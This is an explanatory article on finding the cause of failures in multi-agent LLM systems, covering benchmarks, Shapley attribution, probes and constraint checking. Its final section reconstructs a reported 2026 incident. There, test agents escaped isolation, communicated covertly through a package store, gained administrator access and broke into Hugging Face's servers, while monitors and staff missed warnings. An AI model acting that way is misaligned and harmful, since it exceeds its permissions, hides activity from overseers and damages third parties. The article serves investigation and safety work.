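- Specification and system design, such as an agent that disobeys the task's requirements or a system that loses part of the conversation.
- Misalignment between agents, such as an agent that fails to ask for clarification or ignores what another agent told it.
- Verification, such as an agent that does not check a result properly before the system relies on it.

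The accounts run fits all three. The engineer designed a handoff that left out the search result, and the checking agent did not ask which accounts were on hold and approved the list without the information it needed. A MAST label applies to the whole run, so an analyst can record a verification failure without deciding which agent should have prevented it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also lets analysts give one failure several labels, because a failure's causes may interact.

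A coordination failure may have no single responsible agent because it results from how several agents' actions relate to each other. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. Each agent that moved towards the majority may have had a sensible reason, since the majority is often right. In another case, agents settled on a midpoint between their views, and the researchers could not match this to any single MAST entry.

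The categories also depend on how engineers build the system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some MAST failures, such as a reset of the shared conversation, no longer arise. Other failures appear that MAST doesn't include, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover. An investigator would struggle to find a decisive step for that failure, because the harm comes from the agents not making a request.

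### Mistakes that are harmful only together, and mistakes that are each enough

Even when an investigator can identify every mistake, two patterns make it hard to decide which one was responsible for the failure. Both are standard problems in the theory of causation, and small changes to the accounts example can produce them.

Suppose first that the checking agent receives the search result. The system now deletes the nine accounts only if the summarising agent drops the flags and the checking agent overlooks them. Correcting either mistake would prevent the harm, so each looks fully responsible when an investigator tests it alone.

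Now suppose there is no checking agent, and the execution agent ignores the list and deletes every idle account it can find. Correcting only the summary would not save the nine accounts, because the execution agent would still ignore the list. Correcting only the execution agent would not save them either, because it would then follow a list that includes them. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A usual example is two fires that merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. If something is a cause only when the harm would not have happened without it, neither mistake is a cause, even though nothing else went wrong.

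The two rules for the decisive step lead to these results:

| Pattern | Who&When rule | TraceElephant rule | Mistakes to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only together | The earlier mistake | The later mistake | Either one |
| Each enough for the harm | Neither mistake | The earlier mistake | Both |

The entry "neither mistake" holds only if the execution agent would still go wrong after the summary had been corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this adjustment also corrects the execution agent's separate mistake, then correcting the summary counts as making the run succeed, and step 3 becomes decisive. But an engineer who relied on that label and repaired only the summarising agent would lose the accounts again.

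Correcting one step at a time would show no effect for either mistake, as with duplicate messages in a removal test, so the engineer would have to correct both in the same rerun. If she didn't know which two steps to correct, a run of 29 steps would give her 406 pairs to test.

### Dividing responsibility with Shapley values

An investigator can divide responsibility among the mistakes instead of choosing one. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes how researchers apply it to agents by treating each agent as a player and measuring how the result changes when that player joins the others. Shah applies it to steps. The investigator keeps some of the original actions, lets the agents choose again at all other steps, and estimates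 the probability of harm.

Consider the version of the accounts example in which the checking agent receives the search result. Suppose that a new summary drops the flags 70% of the time, that a new check misses this half of the time, and that the execution agent always follows the check. The original approval, if kept, lets any summary through. These invented figures give four probabilities:

| Original actions kept | Probability of harm |
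|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 |
| Summary only | 0.50 |
| Approval only | 0.70 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The investigator adds the two actions in each possible order, notes how much each raises the probability of harm, and takes the average:

```
order                    summary adds           approval adds
summary, then approval   0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15     1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50
approval, then summary   1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30     0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35
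average                  0.225                  0.425
```

The two shares add up to 0.65, the whole increase in risk from 0.35 to 1. The effects found by single-step tests need not add up to the whole increase. Suppose two mistakes cause harm only together. An investigator who tests each mistake while keeping the other in place will find that each has an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2. If she instead replaces the other mistake with a correct action, both effects are zero. The Shapley value gives each mistake one half.

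Shah tested the method on a simulated run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero. The total was 0.909, compared with the correct 0.91. The calculation therefore worked on a case with a known answer, but simulated steps are much simpler than agents that read and rewrite each other's messages.

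Shapley values rest on several conditions for a fair division. The shares must add up to the total effect, two steps that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a step that never changes anything must get nothing. Most people would accept these conditions, but the investigator also has to make choices that affect the shares.

The result depends most on what replaces an action that the investigator doesn't keep. In the calculation above, the agents chose again. The summarising agent drops the flags so often that this particular summary added little risk, so it got the smaller share. If it dropped them every time, its share would be zero. If the investigator instead replaced each action with a correct one, both shares would be one half. An agent's habitual mistake can therefore look harmless or serious depending on which replacement she uses.

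Some combinations are also artificial. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents reuse and transform each other's messages. If the investigator keeps the original approval but lets the summarising agent write a new summary, the approval refers to a text that no longer exists.

Two steps have 4 possible combinations, five have 32, and 29 have more than 500 million. Shah therefore samples random orders, which makes the shares less precise. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also use sampling in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*. They multiply each agent's Shapley value by a simulated estimate of how much the result would improve if that agent performed normally. They concede that the causal principle behind their method has limits when agents work in feedback loops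 or fail jointly, which are among the cases where dividing responsibility would be most useful.

Both patterns in the previous table can also produce equal shares. When two mistakes are each enough for the harm, whichever comes first in the order adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages one half, just as when the mistakes are harmful only together. The engineer has to repair both agents if each mistake is enough for the harm, but only one of them if the mistakes are harmful only together, so she needs the four probabilities as well as the shares.

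### Debugging, blame and prevention

Single-step labels make sense for debugging, because a developer with a long failed run needs somewhere to start. Zhang and colleagues argue that an evaluation should lead to improvements, and a label gives the developer a particular agent and step to examine. The label can be useful even if it isn't the only correct one. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed task, and a developer may need only one.

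A single label also makes an attribution method easy to score, since the method's answer either matches the label or doesn't. Single labels take less work to produce, too. The Who&When experts spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or 27 minutes each. The experts working with In and colleagues spent about 346 hours on 289 runs, or 72 minutes each, although that included three independent readings of every step.

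Labels are more useful in large numbers, because a developer can see which agents fail most often without trusting every label. In Who&When's hand-built system, the browsing agent made more decisive mistakes than any other agent, and three automated methods all identified it as the most frequent source of failure, even though they were wrong about many individual runs. In TraceElephant, coordinating and planning agents were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system. A developer could use such figures to decide which agent to improve first.

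As a compromise that keeps the disagreement visible, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and advise developers to begin with those that everyone marked. In the accounts run, all three experts might mark step 3, the summary, and two might mark step 4, the check. The engineer would then begin with the summary but would also look at the check.

The decisive step is a poor basis for blame. When two mistakes are harmful only together, the Who&When rule selects one based on the order in which the agents acted, which has little to do with fault. The TraceElephant rule is closer to ordinary ideas of responsibility because it takes into account whose job it was to catch the mistake. But it can select a checking agent that never received the information it needed, even though the engineer who designed the handoff had more power to prevent the harm. To assign blame fairly,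 an investigator needs to know what each agent and person was supposed to do, what they knew, and what they could have changed.

Investigators who want to prevent a repeat may stop once they have a single label, before looking for the factors that contributed to the faulty steps. The engineer can start that search from the decisive step. After correcting the summarising agent's instruction, she could use fault injection to check whether anything later in the system would stop the deletion if a summary dropped the flags again.

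## Whether AI models can find the cause in a record

People who agree on what counts as the cause of a failure still have to find it, and a full record may be too long to read closely. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected traces for *TRAIL* that averaged about 287,000 tokens for research questions and 617,000 for software repairs. Annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each. A company with thousands of runs a day can't pay people to read every trace this way, so researchers are testing whether language models can do it. METR used AI agents for some of this reading after the July attack on Hugging Face.

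Published scores range from zero to 95%, partly because researchers test under different conditions. Some use natural failures, which agents produced while doing ordinary tasks. Others use fault injection, which plants an error in a run that would otherwise have gone well. This saves the work of labelling, but a planted error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes by itself.

Researchers also differ in whether they tell the model what the correct result would have been. After a known harm, an investigator can often supply the correct result. The engineer in the accounts example, for instance, knows that the system should have deleted 403 accounts. A company screening its runs for unnoticed errors usually doesn't know the correct result.

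### Three ways of showing a model the log

Who&When contains only natural failures. Zhang and colleagues took them from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from the hand-built Magentic-One and have between 5 and 130 steps. The researchers compared three ways of presenting a log to a model:

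- All at once: the model reads the task and the whole log, then names the responsible agent and the decisive step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether it contains a mistake. The search ends at the first step it calls a mistake.
- Halving: the model decides whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, then does the same with the half it chose, until one step remains.

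A model that reads the log step by step may stop at a harmless slip and never reach the serious mistake. A model that repeatedly halves the log to narrow the search can't recover if it picks the wrong half. A log of 128 steps requires seven such choices, and if the model made each correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would find the right step in 21% of cases.

The results from May 2025, with GPT-4o as the reader, were poor. These are averages over the short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the question:

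| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline figures of 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step came from different methods. Reading the whole log at once helped GPT-4o compare the agents' behaviour, while reading it in small pieces helped it find a particular step. A method that combined the two, first picking an agent and then checking only that agent's steps, found the right step in 12.3% of the long logs. It used about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for reading the whole log at once.

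On the short logs, the step-by-step method found the right step 25.5% of the time when GPT-4o was given the correct answer and 15.3% of the time when it wasn't. Random choice would have scored 19.1%, so without the answer GPT-4o did worse than chance, as it did with the other two methods. On the long logs, none of the three methods exceeded 8.8%, and all of them came close to zero in runs of more than 90 steps.

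An answer that is off by a few steps can still save an investigator time. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labeled mistake, reading the whole log at once succeeded in 43.1% of the long logs. An engineer who started with the 11 steps centered on the model's answer would often find the mistake without reading the other hundred.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on the same logs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these scores in October:

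| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Zheng, Wu and colleagues define the task as giving the model only the transcript, so the 2026 scores are best compared with the 2025 results in which models weren't given the correct answer. In those results, GPT-4o's best step scores across the three basic methods were 16.6% on the short logs and 8.8% on the long ones. The best models in 2026 scored 52.4% and 39.3%. Some of the gain may have come from newer models seeing Who&When's labels in training, because the dataset has been public since May 2025.

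The test was also small. Zheng, Wu and colleagues do not give the number of logs, but every percentage for the long logs matches a whole number out of 28, and every percentage for the short logs matches a whole number out of 63. So they probably tested 28 long logs and 63 short ones, about half of Who&When, and used the rest to train the probes described below. If so, Opus 5 found the right step in 10 of the 28 long logs and Opus 4.8 in 11, and a difference of one log is no evidence that the older model is better. The 95% Wilson interval for Opus 5's accuracy on the long logs runs from about 21% to 54%.

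A larger test suggests that finding the cause remains very difficult in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures from five sources, including software repair, travel planning and web tasks. The runs averaged 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps followed the decisive one. The models received the task and the history but no labels. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17% when it read the whole record at once.

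Organising the record helped. The researchers' own method summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspect steps, and then retrieves the original text of those steps and the instruction that the acting agent had received. The model can then judge whether the agent made the mistake or inherited it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 30%, and the best result with any model was 31.5%. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of computation, so some of the improvement may come from using more of it.

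In the accounts example, such a method would show the model the summarising agent's output alongside the instruction to write one short line. The model would have to decide whether that instruction already contained the mistake. A reasonable person could answer either way, as the two definitions of a decisive step showed.

People also disagree about these runs. Two annotators who independently labelled the same run chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and chose steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed the runs that remained ambiguous. A model that matches the final label 30% of the time is therefore still unreliable, but some of its mismatches reflect the difficulty of choosing one step.

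Scores for naming the responsible agent also need caution, because a fixed guess can beat a model. In *LongRCA Bench*, always naming the role most often responsible in each source would be right 40.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading the full set of runs all at once, scored 26.2%. An engineer who already knows which of her agents fails most often may learn little from a model that names the same agent.

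### What a model's activations contain

Zheng, Wu and colleagues suspected that models recognise the faulty step more often than they report it. To investigate this, they trained probes on seven open-weight models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters:

1. They gave a model a complete failed run without changing the model.
2. At the last token of each step, they recorded the model's activations at two places in every layer.
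3. For each place, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the labelled faulty step from all the others. Since each run has only one faulty step, they gave it extra weight in training.
4. On new runs, the classifier scored every step, and the step with the highest score became the prediction.

```
score of step k = w · xₖ + b

xₖ = rescaled activations at the last token of step k
w  = weights learned from the labelled runs
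b  = a constant
```

On the short logs, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step in 47.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of asking the model. On the long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

They then tried to close the gap with an intervention they call grafting. It uses attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens influence the current one:

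1. Find "locator" heads. Just before the model answers, each head spreads its attention over the log, and the step that receives the most counts as the head's vote. The researchers keep up to five of the heads whose votes most often match the labels in the training runs.
2. Find "writer" heads, the ones that contribute most to the step number the model gives as its answer, whether or not that number is right.
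3. On a new run, count the locators' votes and push the writers' output towards the number of the winning step.

Grafting found the right step more often than any of the three ways of asking, for all seven models and on both sets of logs. For the smallest Qwen model, the score rose from 23.8% to 38.1% on the short logs and from 10.7% to 28.6% on the long ones. Grafting helped less consistently with naming the agent. Qwen 7B named the right agent in 32.1% of the long logs with grafting, but in 64.3% when the researchers asked it to choose an agent before choosing a step.

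These results show that the activations contain useful information that the small models fail to turn into answers. They do not establish that a model had worked out the answer and withheld it. The classifier learned from labelled failures, which the prompted model never saw, and it may have learned where mistakes usually occur. In some collections, guessing the usual position is enough for a high score. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of runs by AI agents doing scientific work, has 116 runs with errors, and in 68.1% of them the first error is at the first step. Always guessing the first step would therefore score 68.1% on these runs, higher than any of the step scores in the table above.

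Zheng, Wu and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that uses only each step's position or its words. They also don't explain how they chose among the probes for a model's many layers. If they reported the probe that did best on the test runs, luck would raise the scores, especially with only 28 long logs.

Grafting has a similar limit. It needs no label for the run under investigation, but the researchers used labels to select the locator heads. A head may also attend to a step because the step is long or contains an error message, even if the model hasn't identified it as a mistake. Forcing the heads' vote into the answer shows that the vote was more accurate than the model's own choice, but it doesn't establish that the model had hidden knowledge of the mistake.

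The experiments also do not show that the best current models contain answers that they do not give. The most accurate probe scored below GPT-5.6 Terra's ordinary answers on the short logs and below Opus 4.8's on the long ones. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have the weights needed to repeat the test on those models.

### Checking each step against constraints

Many narrow questions may be easier for a model to answer than one broad one. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research that checks a failed run against constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Some constraints come from tool descriptions or a company's written policy and apply to every run. Others come from the task and what has happened so far in the run.

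Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. In one example, an agent looks up a shop's products and tells a customer that 11 kinds of T-shirt are available. The constraint counts the available shirts in the tool's response and compares the result with the agent's statement. A useful constraint for the accounts run might be:

```
guard       an agent summarises accounts found in the database
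assertion   the summary identifies every account under legal hold
at step 3   violated: 9 accounts flagged in the input, none in the output
```

AgentRx uses ordinary code to check some assertions, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model to check the rest. It records every violation with its evidence. Another model then reads the run, the violations and a checklist of failure types, and identifies the first failure that the agents did not recover from. This model can disregard violations that seem irrelevant.

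Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 natural failures, with GPT-5 as the model. The inputs they list do not include the correct answer to the task. The table compares AgentRx's highest score in each group with the score of the same model without the added evidence:

| Source of the runs | Runs | Right step, model alone | Right step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service for a shop) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
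| Flash (faults in cloud services) | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Samples from two earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gain is about five runs out of 39 for τ-bench, but only one or two runs in each of the next two groups. The gain may also be slightly exaggerated, because Barke and colleagues tried several configurations and the best one differed between groups. Scores on Flash are high largely because its runs are short, with a median of three steps. The checklist alone did as well as anything else on those runs.

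These gains are smaller than those publicized for the system. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced a first version with 115 runs, claims an improvement of 23.6 percentage points over prompting. The revised paper claims a relative improvement of 75%, but over an adapted version of the Who&When method. The comparison in the table shows the effect of the constraints more clearly, because it keeps the same model and changes only the evidence.

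A list of violations can also mislead the model. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF, though it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the system at step 51, which was a real violation but came long after the mistake. Constraints also reveal only the errors they are written to check for, and here a language model writes them. The administrator's request mentions legal holds, so a model might well write the constraint above, but it would have less reason to do so if the exception appeared only in a company policy that nobody had supplied.

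AgentRx costs about 18 cents per run in its cheaper configuration, compared with 5 cents for the model alone. The list of violations may be more useful to an engineer than the improved score, because even if the model then names the wrong step, she can check whether nine flags went in and none came out.

### Ranking suspects without a language model

Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang's *AgentTrace: Causal Graph Tracing for Root Cause Analysis in Deployed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and uses no language model to analyse a failure. Published in March 2026, it shares only its name with the logging framework by AlSayyad and colleagues. The program turns a log into a graph in which each action is a point. It links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages to the agents that received them, and data to the actions that used it. Starting from the action where the error became visible, it follows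 the links backwards and gives every earlier action it reaches a score:

```
score = 0.70 × position  +  0.20 × structure  +  0.05 × content
        +  0.03 × flow  +  0.02 × confidence

position    where the action is in the run, and how far from the visible error
structure   how many other actions it is linked to, directly or indirectly
content     words such as "error" or "maybe", and unusual length
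flow        changes of agent, the agent's role, and messages
confidence  how certain the agent's wording is
```

The action with the highest score is the most likely cause. In a test on 550 failures, this was the right action 94.9% of the time, and the analysis took about a tenth of a second. GPT-4 found the right action 68.5% of the time.

All 550 failures were synthetic. For each one, a program generated a correct run of 8 to 15 actions, planted a bug and added its effects to later steps. Wang chose the weights using 50 more runs of the same kind. The method did not need the correct answer to the task, but it had to be given the step where the error became visible. GPT-4 also received that step, along with a description of the error. The GPT-4 version was from June 2023, so the comparison provides little evidence about current models.

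Position alone gave the right answer in 87.3% of cases, which is suspiciously high. The generator placed 60% of the bugs at steps 2 and 3, so if it used both equally often, always guessing step 2 would be right about 30% of the time. The position score must have reflected some regular relation between the planted bug and the visible error. Wang argues that position should matter in deployed systems too, because early decisions shape everything that follows.

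Natural failures offer less support for this. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used 143 of the TRAIL traces to test guesses based only on a step's position. The best guess, the middle of the run, was right in 10% of the research traces and 3% of the software ones. In the accounts example, Wang's program could easily rank step 3 first, because it is an early step not far from the deletion. The program would rank step 3 just as highly if the summary had been correct and the checking agent had received the flags and ignored them.

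Planted errors may also contain clues in their wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple program that classifies steps by the words they contain. On planted failures, the word program was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 48.1%. On natural failures, the word program was right only 20.0% of the time and GPT-4.1 54.5%. Two thirds of the test failures were planted, so the two methods had about the same overall score, which hid the word program's poor results on natural failures.

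The planted and natural failures in that test also came from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the reversal. In a further experiment on 468 failures of one kind, the word program did clearly better than a program that used only a step's structure, but only when the errors were planted rather than natural. Some researchers now take precautions. *BLADE* (2026), for example, withholds the correct answers and removes leftover construction data that would reveal the location of a planted error.

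### Finding every error in a trace

In the tests described so far, the model has to identify one step. In TRAIL, it has to list every error, with its location and type, so there is no need to decide which error was decisive. TRAIL's 148 traces contain 1,987 spans, and annotators found 841 errors in 575 of those spans. The research traces come from a multi-agent system that answers GAIA questions, and the software traces come from a single agent. The agents made the errors themselves, but Deshpande and colleagues provoked some of the errors in the software runs by limiting the length of the agent's output and forcing it to explore.

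The main score, joint accuracy, is the share of a model's reported errors that match an annotated error in both location and type. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces. Some traces were too long for any of the models to read in full.

Some types of error were especially hard for the models to recognise. Almost every model scored zero at recognising failures to retain information or instructions from the context, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.18 out of 1. The nine lost flags in the accounts example are an error of this type. Recognising such an error requires detecting that something is missing, whereas a malformed tool call is visible in the text.

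Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, repeated the test with newer models in May 2026 and added a system that checks each span separately:

| Method | Research traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 10.6% | 0.0% |
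| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate checks | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The separate checks test, for example, whether a step followed its instructions and whether its reasoning was sound. Other checks look at the whole run for problems that no single span would reveal, such as repeated tool calls. GPT-5.4 did the judging in the last two rows, so the difference comes from how the researchers used it.

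The size of the difference depends on the measure. Joint accuracy considers only the errors that a method reports and does not count the ones it misses. On a measure that also penalises missing types of error, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.434 to 0.547 on the research traces and from 0.504 to 0.698 on the software traces. These gains are useful but far from fourfold. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and no independent group appears to have repeated their result.

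Separate checks could still miss the harmful summary in the accounts run. The summarising agent was told to write one short line, and it did, so a check only of whether it followed its instructions would approve the step. The engineer would need a check that compares the summary with the search result and the administrator's request.

A model can also investigate a trace by forming a suspicion and looking up the relevant parts. In October 2026, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tested such an agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol. On TRAIL's research traces, the agent's joint accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than that of the best method that read each trace in one or two calls. The agent cost two to three times as much, partly because ruling out a type of error can require reading the entire trace. That is a small expense for investigating the disappearance of nine protected accounts, but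 it may be too much for a company that wants to check every run.

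## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was reconstructed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is the best-documented case of harm by a system of AI agents, and investigators had to combine several of the kinds of evidence described so far to reconstruct it.

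The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, using an internal store of software packages as a message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

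Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine its records on its premises. They and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August.

### Evidence divided between two companies

Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the incident three days later. In its investigation, the company had identified stolen credentials and already replaced some of them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and an account at an outside storage service where the intruders kept files.

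Hugging Face therefore had good evidence of what had happened on its own systems, and a clue to where the attack came from. But the agents' reasoning and nearly all their messages were in OpenAI's records. Hugging Face could hardly have learned from its own logs that the intruders were hundreds of agents working on separate test questions, or what they hoped to find.

OpenAI had those records but did not know that they concerned Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The activity came from later agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

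On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found the link when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials and recognised the storage account. Distributed tracing would have joined the two companies' records through a shared trace id. Here the stolen credentials joined them, but only after people at both companies had compared their evidence.

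OpenAI's investigation then established much of the technical extent of the attack, finding that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI also found that its staff and monitoring tools had noticed related activity several times before the attack:

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
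|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the package store unavailable, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |

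By 8 July, agents in the new tests had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not realised that the earlier board existed or that communication between agents mattered. It accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The responders on 27 June followed a signal to the right test and identified the message board, so better logging would not have solved this problem. They lacked a reason to treat agents writing to one another as a danger in itself. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident.

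OpenAI already had software that checked agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but it is weak evidence that the software would catch a different incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with this one in mind.

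### Finding out how much of the record was missing

The outside investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. After grouping the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

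OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much this had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and they could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and put the true share at roughly 30%. By then the investigators had submitted two versions of their report, based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

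For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, 1,196 in total. The investigators now had about 1,300 distinct transcripts, including the earlier ones, all with the agents' full reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced each, identified the probable author of six more, and could not identify an author for the last one. Five of the six came from times that the transcript did not cover. They conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the second figure has a 95% Wilson interval of about 86% to 97%.

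This check takes little effort, and any investigator who has a list of messages or actions from a separate source can do the same. But it does not correct for how the agents were selected. The investigators analysed only agents that had used the board, so they could not compare them with the many thousands of agents in the same tests that never used it.

### Working out who knew what, and when

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. Without these, the investigators could not tell whether an agent had acted before or after another agent posted a discovery. They therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between:

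```
time of step k  =  t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁)/(k₂ − k₁)

t₁, t₂ = nearest known times before and after step k
k₁, k₂ = the steps at which the agent learned those times
```

If an agent saw that it was 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 220, the formula puts step 205 at 14:02:30. This assumes that every step takes equally long, which is often false, so the investigators tested the formula by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the formula is over long stretches without any.

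OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. For ten of these, an agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times were correct to within seconds. The investigators had estimated the times of the other ten, and were correct to within a few minutes. Their times for the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials, the first leak of internal data and the first command run on a Hugging Face server also agree with those in OpenAI's own report to within ten minutes. This agreement may not be fully independent, because the investigators took some technical details from timelines that the two companies had published earlier.

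The investigators next had an AI model pick out the most important messages that each agent had written and read, and matched the two lists. The result is a partial provenance graph, which let them follow the attack back to a question:

1. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records of other agents' runs. It asked whether anyone had credentials for the site.
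2. At about 09:40 on 10 July, a second agent found working credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and posted them.
3. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the second agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. A third agent repeated this and posted the method.
4. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. At about 16:00, one of them succeeded in running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

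None of these agents called another, so a trace built from calls would have shown separate programs using the same package store. The agents influenced one another through text, as happened with the words "safe to delete" in the accounts example.

The chain does not identify one responsible agent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. If the second agent had found no credentials, another agent that was searching might have found some a few hours later. Removing any single step might therefore have delayed the attack without preventing it, but nobody has tested this.

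The two reports also differ on how many working credentials the agent found in the second step. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two, while OpenAI counts 14. They may have counted different things, but the difference could also reflect an error in an otherwise well-supported chronology.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face's records could show which private files the agents had copied. Some of these files contained material from security tests like the one the agents were taking. An investigator who knew only this would reasonably conclude that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

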